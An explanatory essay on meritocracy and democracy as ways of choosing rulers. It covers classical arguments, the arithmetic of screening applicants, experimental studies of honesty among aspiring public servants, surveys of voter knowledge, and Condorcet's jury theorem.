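# Meritocracy and democracy as ways of choosing who governs, and what follows if most people are unworthy of power

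## Two principles for choosing rulers

Meritocracy holds that power should go to the people best able to use it well, while democracy holds that everyone should have an equal say in who governs. Most modern states apply both principles, electing legislators but mostly appointing civil servants for their qualifications and experience. The principles conflict when an equal vote would not choose the people who would govern best, and the conflict is sharpest for anyone who concludes that most people are unworthy of power. Someone who believes this has reason to fear opening office to all, but as much reason to fear whoever would select rulers on merit, since the selectors come from the same population.

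The power at issue is positional power, which comes with an office or post and passes to the next holder. A judge can send someone to prison, but loses that power on retiring, and a successor takes it over. Because the power stays with the post, a society needs some rule for filling each vacancy. One such rule is open access, under which anyone may compete for a position of power or enter a draw for it. Applicants may still have to pass an exam, satisfy a promotion board or win an election. Such procedures are called screening, and their purpose is to let worthy people through and keep others out.

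Democracy is rule in which all adult citizens have an equal say, either directly or by choosing and removing those who govern. Ancient Athens, which gave women, slaves and resident foreigners no say, does not meet this definition, and neither does the United States before women secured the vote in 1920. Athens filled most of its offices by sortition, a random draw from the citizens. Sortition gives people an equal chance of holding power rather than an equal vote on who holds it, and whether it counts as democratic or meritocratic is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) discusses a lottery for the right to vote among meritocratic proposals, though Claudio López-Guerra, the philosopher who developed it, considers it democratic.

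Political meritocracy is the view that institutions should give power to those particularly well suited to rule. *Political Meritocracy and Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick 2025) sorts current proposals into two families: a hierarchy of officials who enter by examination and rise by promotion, and elections in which better-informed citizens have more voting power. The philosopher David Estlund introduced a related term, epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge. Some writers use it for political meritocracy in general, but it is more useful as the name of one kind, in which people with more political knowledge get more power, usually through voting rules.

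There is no sharp line between these systems and democracy as countries practise it. James Madison wanted the United States Senate to be a body of enlightened citizens who would check the passions of the lower house, and every democracy denies children the vote because people doubt their judgement.

The word "meritocracy" is much younger than the idea. It is usually credited to the British sociologist Michael Young, whose satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* came out in 1958, but it had appeared in print two years earlier, in pieces by Jean Floud, Alan Fox and Paul Lamartine Yates. All four were English academics who moved in similar left-wing circles, so Young may well have invented the word, as he said he had. It began as a term of disapproval. Young satirised the wider ideal of a society that distributes jobs and income by merit, which the American philosopher Michael Sandel attacks today.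 Rule by merit concerns only political power, and a person can accept either ideal while rejecting the other.

### Competence and good faith

A person is worthy of power when they have both the competence to use a given power well and the good faith to use it for others. Someone who lacks either is unworthy. In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined a city with two candidates for a high post. One is a good general but a bad man who is not loyal to the constitution, and the other is loyal and just but lacks military skill. The general might win the war and then turn the army on the city because he lacks good faith, while the just man might lose the war through honest mistakes because he lacks competence.

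Aristotle advised choosing officials for whichever necessary quality is rarer. Few people have military skill, so a city should choose its general for skill. It should choose a steward, or anyone else in a position of trust, for virtue, because the job requires more honesty than most people have but only knowledge that everyone has. He also observed that able and loyal people may still lack self-control. People who know and love their own interests often neglect them for this reason, and they could neglect the public's interests in the same way.

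Whether a person is worthy therefore depends on the post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about merit by noting that, in a conversation about the greatest baseball players, the right answer to whether Albert Einstein had merit is no. The claim that most people are unworthy of power is incomplete unless it specifies which power. It is far more plausible for running a central bank than for sitting on a jury.

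Defenders of political meritocracy often want rulers to have both knowledge and virtue. Landa and Pevnick count political knowledge, expertise and a willingness to put the community's interests above one's own among the relevant capacities. They add that much of the literature, especially on weighted voting, ignores the possibility that able people will knowingly use power for private benefit. Knowledge is easier to screen for than virtue. An examiner can mark a paper on tax law, but anyone who wants office has a strong incentive to act virtuously until they get it, and even a sincere candidate may later give in to temptations they had not faced before.

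Success in office is only evidence of these qualities. The encyclopedia gives the example of a factory full of racist workers. Daryl, an applicant of the race they dislike, has more merit than his rival John because he is more skilled, faster and more careful. Yet he would make fewer widgets there because of how the others would treat him. Similarly, a province may prosper because of a good harvest rather than the governor's merit. This is awkward for meritocrats, most of whom defend their systems by promising better government. If results justify the system, they should prefer the less meritorious candidate whenever that candidate would produce better results.

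### Plato, Mencius, Aristotle and Jefferson

Plato's image of the ship of state, from the fourth century BC, is the most famous argument for rule by the competent. The captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but a little deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation. They deny that anyone can teach it, and they praise anyone who helps them get control of the ship as a fine seaman. A true pilot has to study the seasons, sky, stars and winds, but the crew dismiss such a person as a stargazer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the sailors to be democratic politicians. The true pilot is the philosopher, without whom the ship will run aground.

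Plato gave good faith as much attention as skill. The rulers of his ideal city, the guardians, are tested from youth onwards to see whether fear or pleasure can weaken their devotion to it. They may own no gold or silver and hardly any property, so they have little to gain from misrule. Plato's comparison of ruling to sailing is the weaker part of his argument. People aboard a ship generally want to reach the same port and can all see whether the pilot got them there, but citizens disagree about what their city should aim for, and a ruler's skill does not settle that.

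Mencius, a Confucian thinker of the same century, argued from the division of labour. In *Teng Wen Gong I* (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project), he hears of a teacher named Xu Xing who believes that a worthy prince should plough alongside his people and cook his own meals. Mencius asks whether Xu weaves his own cap and makes his own pots. Xu trades grain for them, because making them would interfere with his farming. Mencius concludes that governing cannot be combined with ploughing either. He says that some people work with their minds and govern, while others work with their strength and support them.

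The conversation then turns to Xu's plan for fixed prices, under which all shoes of one size would cost the same. Mencius objects that things naturally differ in quality, some being worth ten times or ten thousand times as much as others, and that applying a single standard to all of them would throw the kingdom into confusion. Modern Confucians read this as being about people too.

Specialisation shows that somebody should govern full time, but not who. Mencius remarks that it is easy to give away the throne but difficult to find a man who will benefit the kingdom. He did not think worth depended on birth, and in the same chapter he quotes with approval a saying that anyone who exerts himself can become like the sage-king Shun. Confucians wanted officials to be chosen for virtue and talent rather than noble blood.

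Aristotle put the idea into a formula, now known as proportional equality. Distribution is just when people's shares stand in the same ratio as their merits, so that each person receives

share = total × (own merit ÷ everyone's merit added together).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 100 units of some good are divided by merit among three people. A and B have equal merit and C has twice as much as either, so A and B should get 25 units each and C should get 50. It is just to give equal shares only when everyone has equal merit. What counts as merit depends on the thing being distributed. In Aristotle's example, the best flutes should go to the best players, regardless of noble birth.

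A democrat can accept that shares should be proportional to merit. In the Greek cities, the rich thought wealth gave them a greater claim to rule, while the poor pointed to free birth, which all citizens shared. If free citizenship is the relevant merit, all citizens should receive equal shares. Proportional shares also suit offices badly, since an office such as a generalship can't be divided. But offices can still be assigned by the rule for flutes, which gives the best instrument to whoever will play it best.

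On the usual reading, Aristotle supported the rule because he thought people should get what they deserve. The Confucian case rests mainly on consequences, and scholars dispute which kind of reason Plato had. The difference matters because the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people's talents come from nature and upbringing, so nobody deserves them in any strong sense. As Landa and Pevnick point out, this objection does not affect the standard argument for political meritocracy, which is based on what society gains from able rulers, whether or not those rulers deserve their talents.

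In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Adams (1813)*, the retired American president drew a democratic conclusion from a premise that Plato could have accepted. He wrote that there is a "natural aristocracy" among men, based on virtue and talents, and an artificial one based only on wealth and birth. He suggested that the best form of government may be the one that most effectively selects the natural aristocrats for office, and he wanted citizens to choose them in free elections. He thought wealth would sometimes corrupt voters and birth would sometimes blind them, but too rarely to endanger society, and that frequent elections would let them dismiss an unfaithful official before the damage became irreparable.

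Jefferson had also tried to make good rulers more likely through legislation. Virginia abolished entails and primogeniture, the inheritance rules that kept great estates in one family and passed them to the eldest son. Another of his bills, which the legislature had not adopted, would have put a free school in every district of five or six miles square and sent the best pupils on to higher schools and a university at public expense.

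Jefferson's predecessor, John Adams, agreed within three weeks that a natural aristocracy exists, in *John Adams to Thomas Jefferson*. But according to First Things' *Jefferson, Adams, and the Natural Aristocracy*, Adams thought the rise of such people inevitable, feared their influence and wanted to confine it to a senate. Jefferson, who understood this as a plan to contain the rich and well-born, replied that giving people power in order to stop them from doing mischief only arms them for it.

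Jefferson's trust in voters depended on Americans having land or a comfortable living. He expected the city crowds of Europe to use the same freedom to destroy everything public and private.

### Who may hold office, who chooses and who can remove

Plato and Jefferson agreed that the best should rule, but disagreed about who can recognise the best and who may dismiss them. The question "Who should rule?" covers who may hold office, who chooses the holder, and who can remove the holder. As the table shows, a system can be open on one of these questions and closed on the others. The last row is the scheme of the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted the more educated to have extra votes.

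| System | Who may hold office | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian lot | Adult male citizens above a minimum age | Chance | The citizens, through the assembly and the courts |
| Plato's guardians | Those who pass years of training and tests | The existing guardians | Nobody outside the guardians |
| Chinese imperial examinations | In principle most men, if they pass | Examiners and the imperial government | The emperor and senior officials |
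| Modern elections | Nearly all adult citizens | Voters, with one vote each | Voters, at the next election |
| Mill's plural voting | As in modern elections | Voters, with more votes for the more educated | The same voters, with the same weights |

The Chinese examinations opened official careers to men without noble families, but those men had no say in who examined them or who could dismiss them, and the throne stayed hereditary. Mill's scheme, by contrast, would let an uneducated candidate stand for parliament and would change only how much each vote counted. Athens chose officials by lot, without trying to find the best person, and relied on holding them to account. But it elected its generals, whose mistakes could be fatal.

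Landa and Pevnick argue that each type of regime has its own version of equal opportunity for power, which complicates the common complaint that meritocracy denies people equality. Electoral democracy gives everyone one vote, a lottery gives everyone the same chance of office, and a meritocracy, if it works as its defenders intend, gives everyone a fair competition. They take an example from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in which a shy but politically able citizen has little hope of winning an election and might reasonably feel better treated by an exam. The example is a good one about choosing rulers, but it doesn't apply to removing them, because elections give the shy citizen a vote on whether rulers stay and exams don't.

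Landa and Pevnick also find political meritocracy weakest at removing leaders. An election shows how much support a government has, which gives a losing leader reason to leave peacefully. Under a hierarchy of officials with no national elections, opponents of an unpopular leader may need a damaging revolt just to find out how many people agree with them. Retirement ages and term limits guarantee that leaders change eventually, but they do not let anyone remove a bad one early.

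Open access to office determines only who is eligible. Someone who fears unworthy rulers can therefore restrict eligibility, or keep it open and rely on better choosers and quicker removal. Plato restricted eligibility and left removal to the guardians themselves, while Jefferson kept it broad and trusted the voters, provided that they could vote again soon.

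## The argument that open access to power is dangerous if most people are unworthy

The case for restricting who may hold office, as Plato did, rests on a short argument:

1. Most people are unworthy of great power.
2. Under open access, the people who hold power will resemble the population or be worse.
3. Unworthy holders of power do serious harm.
4. Therefore, a society should restrict access to power.

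The conclusion also depends on whoever restricts access letting in worthier people than open access would. Plato trusted the existing guardians to do this, but someone who thinks that most people are unworthy has less reason to trust those who control access.

A state can restrict access to power by barring a whole class of people from office, or by letting everyone compete and setting a demanding test. The French declaration of rights of 1789, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as an example of Enlightenment meritocracy, took the second approach. Its sixth article made all citizens equally eligible for public positions, "without distinction except that of their virtues and talents". To justify barring people outright, a defender of the argument has to show that testing everyone would work less well.

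### Unworthy of any power, or only of great power

If most people were unfit for any power, they would be unfit even to vote. Whether they are unfit to vote depends partly on what voters know and how well majorities judge, which the next section examines.

Since worthiness depends on the post, the first premise is easier to defend if it covers only great power, but it then supports a much narrower conclusion. One vote among millions is a very small power, so a person can think hardly anyone should be president and still think everyone should help choose one. The argument goes wrong when someone defends the premise with examples about presidents and then applies the conclusion to voters.

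Whether the premise is true also depends on how much good faith an office requires. In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad combined 11 experiments in which people could lie anonymously for a small bonus. In most of them, participants guessed a number in their heads, saw the roll of a die, and then reported whether they had guessed correctly. Nobody could check an individual's report, but the researchers could work out how many people had lied by comparing the number of correct guesses reported with the number expected by chance. About 30% lied, according to Dolan (2026) in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*. Most people are therefore honest enough to resist a small temptation even when they cannot be caught.

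A minister who awards building contracts faces much larger temptations. Landa and Pevnick suspect that, without sufficient safeguards, most of us would find it hard not to use political power for private benefit, at least to some degree. So the more power an office has and the less it is supervised, the fewer people are worthy of it. If an office has enough power and no supervision, perhaps no one is. The first premise would then be most convincing, but restricting access would be useless because there would be no worthy people to restrict it to.

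### Why people exempt themselves

People who say that most people are unworthy of power rarely seem to include themselves. They may be right about themselves, but almost everyone has a similar opinion of their own character. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked nearly 300 people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7. On average, they gave themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44. For trustworthiness, the scores were 6.10 and 4.30. But they rated themselves as less sociable than the average person.

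Some of this gap could be reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a cautious person will rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap this caution could justify and subtracted it. Almost every participant still had an inflated view of their own morality, and the inflation was greater than for competence or sociability. Tappin and McKay also cite earlier research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding members of the public.

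If nearly everyone believes they are worthy of power, holding that belief is poor evidence of being worthy. Suppose 10% of people are worthy of some office, and all of them believe they are, as do 90% of the unworthy. Someone who believes they are worthy then has an 11% chance of being right, barely better than the 10% chance that a person picked at random is worthy.

People also misjudge how honest others are. In the experiments that Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad combined, participants overestimated how many of their peers would lie by an average of 13.6 percentage points, whether or not they had lied themselves. Dolan reports a larger error among managers, who often write the rules for other people. On average, 285 managers guessed that 55% of people would cheat in the die game, about 25 points too high. The more dishonesty managers expected, the more they favoured surveillance and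 strict rules, and telling another group of managers the true figures reduced their support for such measures. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and a die game is very different from government. Still, someone deciding whether the public can be trusted with power is likely to make this kind of error.

The first premise could still be true even if the people who assert it are conceited. A critic can consistently say, "Most people are unworthy, and I probably am too." Such a critic has no special claim to office or to choosing who gets it, but can still recommend a procedure that does not depend on their own judgement, such as an anonymously marked exam or a random draw. The case for restricting access then depends on how well the available procedures work.

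### The arithmetic of screening

According to the second premise, power-holders under open access will resemble the population or be worse. They would resemble it if a state filled its offices by a lottery of the whole population that nobody could refuse. Otherwise, the result depends on who applies and who passes the selection process. A simple calculation shows how these two factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of people are worthy of high office, and it assumes each person is either worthy or unworthy, with nothing in between.

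Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 are worthy, that everyone applies, and that a screen passes 80% of the worthy and 20% of the rest. It passes 80 worthy people and 180 unworthy ones, so about 31% of those who pass are worthy, roughly three times the 10% expected from a random draw. But more than two-thirds of those who pass are still unworthy, because unworthy applicants outnumber worthy ones nine to one.

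Now suppose that the unworthy are keener on power than the worthy. This is an example of self-selection, which means that people who seek office differ from those who do not. If all 900 unworthy people apply but only a third of the worthy do, the screen passes 27 worthy people and 180 unworthy ones, and the worthy share drops to 13%. If only a fifth of the worthy apply, the screen passes 16 of them and the share is 8%, so the state would do better to drop the screen and draw names from the whole population.

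The general rule is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of worthy people for each unworthy one. Let *p* be the worthy share of the population. Let *s* be the self-selection ratio, or how many times more likely an unworthy person is to apply than a worthy one. Let *L* be the screen's likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of worthy applicants divided by the pass rate of unworthy ones. Here *L* is 80% ÷ 20% = 4. Self-selection divides the odds by *s* and the screen multiplies them by *L*, so that

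odds that a successful applicant is worthy = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *L*/*s*.

A random draw from the whole population gives odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) of choosing a worthy person. Screening applicants therefore beats a random draw only if *L*, the screen's likelihood ratio, is greater than *s*, the number of times as often the unworthy apply as the worthy. If *L* is 4, screening is better than a random draw when the unworthy apply three times as often as the worthy, and worse when they apply five times as often.

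The rule does not contain *p*, the share of people who are worthy, so the first premise cannot settle whether a screen is better than choosing by lot. But *p* does affect how good the result can be, so the fewer people someone thinks are worthy, the less they should expect from any screen. If 10% of people are worthy, *L*/*s* must reach 9 for half of the successful applicants to be worthy. If 1% are worthy, it must reach 99.

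| How often the unworthy apply, compared with the worthy | Worthy share of applicants | After one screen | After two independent screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| Equally often | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| Three times as often | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| Five times as often | 2% | 8% | 26% |

The second column also gives the result of a random draw among volunteers. When unworthy people are keener to apply, this draw does worse than either screening applicants or drawing from everybody, because nothing corrects for self-selection.

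If everyone applies, a second screen with the same pass rates as the first would raise the worthy share from 31% to 64%, but only if the two screens make their mistakes independently. It would then pass 64 of the 80 remaining worthy people and 36 of the 180 unworthy ones. If the 180 passed the first screen because they are good at feigning virtue, they will probably fool a second interview panel too. If all of them pass again, while the panel turns away a fifth of the worthy as before, the worthy share falls from 31% to 26%. A different kind of test, such as an inspection of someone's past accounts, would help more than another interview.

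The calculation so far assumes that the people who run the screen are competent and honest. If selectors come from the same population as everyone else, only 10% of them are worthy. If the worthy selectors apply the screen properly and the other 90% choose at random, passing half of each group, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.1. Then 11% of successful applicants are worthy, hardly more than the 10% expected from a random draw. If the unworthy selectors instead favour people like themselves, passing 80% of the unworthy and 20% of the worthy, the figure is below 4%. Taking over a selection procedure so that it favours those who control it is known as capture. A defender of restricted access therefore has to explain how the selectors came to be better than the people they select from.

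### Who seeks public posts

Hanna and Wang (2014) studied the self-selection ratio in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, using 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. Students earned half a rupee for each 1 they reported, a full rupee for each 2, and so on up to three rupees for each 6. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but an improbably high total was strong evidence of it. About 34% of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach or exceed only about 1% of the time.

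Students who reported totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those below it. This result is only marginally significant, but the evidence for the link is stronger when Hanna and Wang use the full range of scores. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

To test whether cheating at dice is related to corruption in office, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance another study had already recorded through surprise visits. They paid the nurses in sweets because the government did not allow cash. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been working. A nurse's total was unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same health centre, so the result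 is less likely to reflect only badly run centres.

Hanna and Wang had expected that ability might matter. In their model, a person applies for a government job if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*).

Here *k* is the government wage and *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in the private sector. The term *g*(*P*, *C*) is what the person gains from public service beyond the wage, which increases with their public spirit *P* and their propensity for corruption *C*. An able person gives up a high private salary to work for the government, so something else must attract them, which could be the chance to serve or the chance to take bribes. An exam might then accidentally select unusually corrupt people. But if ability also makes the exam much easier to prepare for, this effect can disappear or even reverse.

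The data showed no such effect. Scores on memory and arithmetic tests had no relation to cheating, and the link between cheating and wanting a government job was no stronger among able students. Selecting applicants by an ability exam would therefore leave their average honesty about the same. Under the rule above, the exam's likelihood ratio for honesty is about 1, so if dishonest people apply more often, successful candidates will be less honest on average than people chosen at random. They would still be more competent, but worth requires both competence and honesty.

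The tendency of less honest students to want government jobs seems modest. A gap of 6.3 points would mean a self-selection ratio of about 1.3 if 20% of the more honest students wanted a government job, and about 1.1 if 50% did. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because lucky rolls put some honest students in the dishonest group, but it is unlikely to be close to 4. A moderately good test of honesty would be enough to correct for this tendency.

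In Denmark the tendency runs the other way. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these fields and closely related ones fill about 60% of the administrative jobs in the Danish central government. The students guessed the roll of a die 40 times and reported their guesses after seeing the result, earning two kroner (about 33 US cents) more for a correct guess than for a wrong one. An honest person would be right one time in six, so Barfort and colleagues estimated how often each student cheated as

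cheat rate = 6/5 × (correct guesses reported ÷ 40 − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 correct guesses, for example, would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, and the others cheated 46% of the time. Among students who almost never cheated, 53% preferred public service, compared with about 35% of those who cheated half the time or more. Dividing 35% by 53% gives a self-selection ratio of about two-thirds, as in the top row of the table. With self-selection like this, a random draw among volunteers would be better than a random draw from everyone.

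Clean government evidently does not require a population that never cheats. Denmark regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, yet Danish students as a whole had an average cheat rate of 42%, and only 14–17% of them practically never cheated.

Money explains part of the difference between the two groups of Danish students. Those who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, where starting salaries were about 5,000 kroner a month lower than in the private sector. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which sector they would choose at various salaries. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, students who still chose the public sector had a cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for the others. The gap shrank as public pay rose and reversed once the public job paid 10,000 kroner more than the private one.

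High official salaries are a common remedy for corruption, and Landa and Pevnick report that Daniel Bell, a leading defender of political meritocracy, includes them among the ways to limit it. A well-paid official may have less need for bribes, but the Danish answers suggest that high salaries would also attract more people who want money. Hypothetical answers may not match real choices, although the students' stated career preferences did predict the jobs of the 155 who had graduated and found work by the end of 2017.

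One explanation for the contrast between India and Denmark is that corruption sustains itself. People who want bribes apply for office where officials take them without punishment, and avoid it where officials rarely get away with it. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites research consistent with this explanation, in which financial advisers with a record of misconduct tended to join deceptive firms. It also cites evidence that honest people tend to leave groups with unethical leaders while dishonest people stay, so self-selection can continue after hiring.

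Russia does not fit this pattern. In *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021) tested about 1,200 students there with a die game, a bribery game and a chance to give money to charity. Russia ranked 138th out of 180 countries in Transparency International's 2018 Corruption Perceptions Index, far worse than India at 78th. Yet in Moscow the students who wanted public-sector careers cheated and bribed less than those who preferred the private sector, and they gave more to charity. However, students who wanted federal posts behaved more like those heading for private firms, and at a regional university would-be civil servants bribed less but cheated more.

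Gans-Morse and colleagues offer several explanations. Greedy students may see better opportunities in Russian business, or the universities may be unusually honest places. Officials may also become corrupt after joining the civil service, in which case even perfect screening for honesty at entry would not prevent corruption.

Screening for good faith is difficult. Gans-Morse (2021), in *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, ran similar games with students at an elite Ukrainian law academy. Those who hoped to become judges, prosecutors and other public-sector lawyers were more likely to cheat and to bribe, and they gave less to charity. Yet they scored higher on a questionnaire about their commitment to public service, so a selection board that trusted it would have preferred them to their more honest classmates. Gans-Morse suggests that some of them may sincerely see themselves as public-spirited,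 in which case even an interviewer skilled at detecting lies would not catch them.

Hanna and Wang also found that direct questions about bribery and success at work were of little use. The nurses' answers predicted neither their dice scores nor their absences, and the students' answers predicted their career preferences inconsistently. India added an ethics section to its main civil service exams in 2011, but these results give reason to doubt that such questions can identify honest candidates. A game that tests people's honesty without their realising it may work better, but probably not for long once it decides who gets a job, because candidates would learn to report an ordinary set of rolls.

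The second premise is therefore true in some places and false in others. Wang warned in The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013) that the Indian results may not apply elsewhere. All these studies compare students who want public careers with students who do not, so they reveal little about the much smaller group who seek the highest offices. A later section covers evidence on elected politicians. The studies do show that the quality of applicants can vary with the pay and opportunities a post offers, which a state can change without excluding anyone.

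### How much harm unworthy holders do

Even minor officials can do real harm. In an experiment in the same Indian state, better attendance by nurses increased babies' birth weight, according to Hanna and Wang. A nurse who stays at home on full pay can therefore harm babies as well as waste public money, but she affects only one health centre, and a surprise visit can catch her. The damage an unworthy person can do depends on how much power the post carries, how many other people have to agree, and how soon somebody can intervene. A foolish general, who can lose an army, can usually do far more damage than one foolish juror among twelve.

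The danger also depends on why the holder is unworthy. A corrupt official who is incompetent may steal less than a competent one. A test of skill alone removes incompetent people but keeps able people of bad faith, like Aristotle's disloyal general. It improves the average official but may make the worst ones more dangerous.

Positional power outlasts its holder, so a society that gives one post great power must fill it well every time. If worthy and unworthy people apply at equal rates and face one screen, each holder has a 31% chance of being worthy, and the chance that five in a row are worthy is about 0.3%. A second independent screen raises these chances to 64% and only 11%. If a single unworthy holder could do irreversible damage, no realistic screen would make such a post safe for long.

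### Restricting access or restricting power

Someone who accepts that most people are unworthy of great power can restrict access to it, so that fewer unworthy people hold power, or restrict power itself, so that an unworthy holder does less damage. Plato restricted access, though his limits on property also reduced what the guardians could gain. Term limits, courts and divided authority restrict power itself, and a later section examines how well they work. The premise that most people are unworthy supports both responses equally, so the original argument's conclusion follows only if the second response is left out.

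Screening applicants and limiting the power of office can be compared by their effect on expected harm, which is the share of holders who are unworthy multiplied by the harm each of them can do. In the example where everyone applies, one screen reduces the unworthy share from 90% to 69%, which cuts expected harm by a little under a quarter. Halving the harm any holder can do would halve expected harm, without anyone having to identify the worthy first. It may also improve the applicants, because thieves have less reason to seek a post with less to steal.

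Restricting power also has drawbacks. A worthy official with half the power may do only half the good, and an emergency may require quick decisions that divided authority prevents. The people who enforce the limits also hold power, and they come from the same population, in which most people are supposedly unworthy.

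## What voters know and how well majorities judge

One vote carries very little power, but votes together decide who holds great power. Voters screen the candidates in an election, so if most voters judge politics badly, unworthy people may win. Whether this happens depends on how badly individuals judge and on whether their mistakes cancel out when the votes are counted.

### What surveys of political knowledge find

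The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly asks American adults to name the three branches of their government: the executive, the legislature and the courts. In 2025, 70% could name all three, according to the center's *Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds*. A year later, a third could not, according to *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026). Freedom of speech was the only one of the five rights in the First Amendment to the US Constitution that more than half of respondents could name in 2026, according to the center.

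Older research is similarly discouraging. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse analysed how people interviewed in 1956 explained what they liked and disliked about parties and candidates. He found that only about 2.5% judged them by an abstract principle such as liberalism or conservatism, and another 9% used such ideas loosely. More than a fifth mentioned no political issue. When interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions over four years, many changed sides so erratically that Converse doubted they had opinions on them.

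Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter compared half a century of American surveys in a 1996 book and found that people knew roughly as much about politics in 1989 as in the 1940s, despite having spent far longer at school. In 1989, about three-quarters could name the vice president, but only about a third knew what majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto. The law professor Ilya Somin cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives.

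### Why voters know so little

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that political ignorance can be rational, because learning about politics takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result. If a vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $6,000 to the voter, then voting for that candidate is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. That is less than the value of a minute spent reading about the candidates.

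The calculation changes for someone who votes for the good of others. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $100, the total benefit is $30 billion, and the same vote is worth $500. So Downs's explanation works best for selfish voters. Public-spirited voters have a reason to study before they vote, though few people do this calculation.

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who debated Somin in 2013, agreed that voters are ignorant but denied that they choose to be. He thought they had a simplistic model of the world. The difference matters because people who know they are ignorant may abstain or guess, and guesses tend to cancel out, whereas people who share a simplistic model will confidently make the same mistake.

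Somin concludes from voters' ignorance that governments should be smaller and more decentralised, so that people can choose between them by moving. People deciding where to move have a good reason to learn about the options, because their decision will determine where they live.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan sorts citizens into three types in *Against Democracy* (2016). Hobbits know and care little about politics. Hooligans have firm opinions and can argue for them, but they look for evidence that supports their side, reject the rest and cannot explain their opponents' views fairly. Vulcans follow the evidence and can state an opposing view in a way that satisfies the people who hold it. Brennan considers the typical American non-voter a hobbit and most regular voters hooligans, and he concedes that nobody is a perfect vulcan.

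These types are caricatures, and no survey has counted them. The political theorist Simone Chambers rejected Brennan's description of most regular voters as hooligans, even for the United States. But his types separate ignorance from bias, which matters when votes are combined. If knowledge often comes with stronger bias, as some researchers claim, teaching hobbits about politics could turn them into hooligans.

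### What the surveys leave out

The surveys mostly measure what people can recall on the spot. In 2022 fewer than half of Americans could name the three branches of government, after two years of better results, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022). During the better years, a pandemic, impeachment inquiries and an attempt to stop Congress from certifying a presidential election had put the branches in the news. Familiarity with the vocabulary of government can rise and fall this quickly, though understanding probably doesn't. The political scientists Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia also found that Americans answered more political questions correctly when they earned a dollar for each right answer or had a day to reply.

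A voter can vote sensibly without knowing most of these facts. Someone who has never heard of a candidate can still read the party label on the ballot, which may be all she needs if she knows roughly what each party wants. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had studied the details.

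Following a party's cues helps people vote as they would if they knew more, but it doesn't show them whether the party is right about an issue such as inflation. Because millions of people follow the same few parties, when a party is wrong, many of its followers make the same mistake.

The surveys show that most citizens could not explain in any detail why one policy is better than another. This does not establish that most people are unfit to vote, because it leaves open whether an electorate of such people chooses badly.

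### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

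*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three people vote independently between two options, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 65% chance of being right. Condorcet showed that whenever each voter's chance is above 50%, the majority's chance rises toward 100% as the group grows.

The reason is easiest to see by adding two voters to a group of 2*m* + 1. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. If the wrong side was ahead by one, two correct votes rescue the decision. If the right side was ahead by one, two wrong votes spoil it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the majority's chance of being right:

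C(2*m* + 1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1),

where C(2*m* + 1, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* people from 2*m* + 1. Everything here is positive except possibly the last factor. If *p* is above one half, every extra pair of voters helps. If *p* is below one half, every extra pair does harm.

| How often each voter is right | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% |
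| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |

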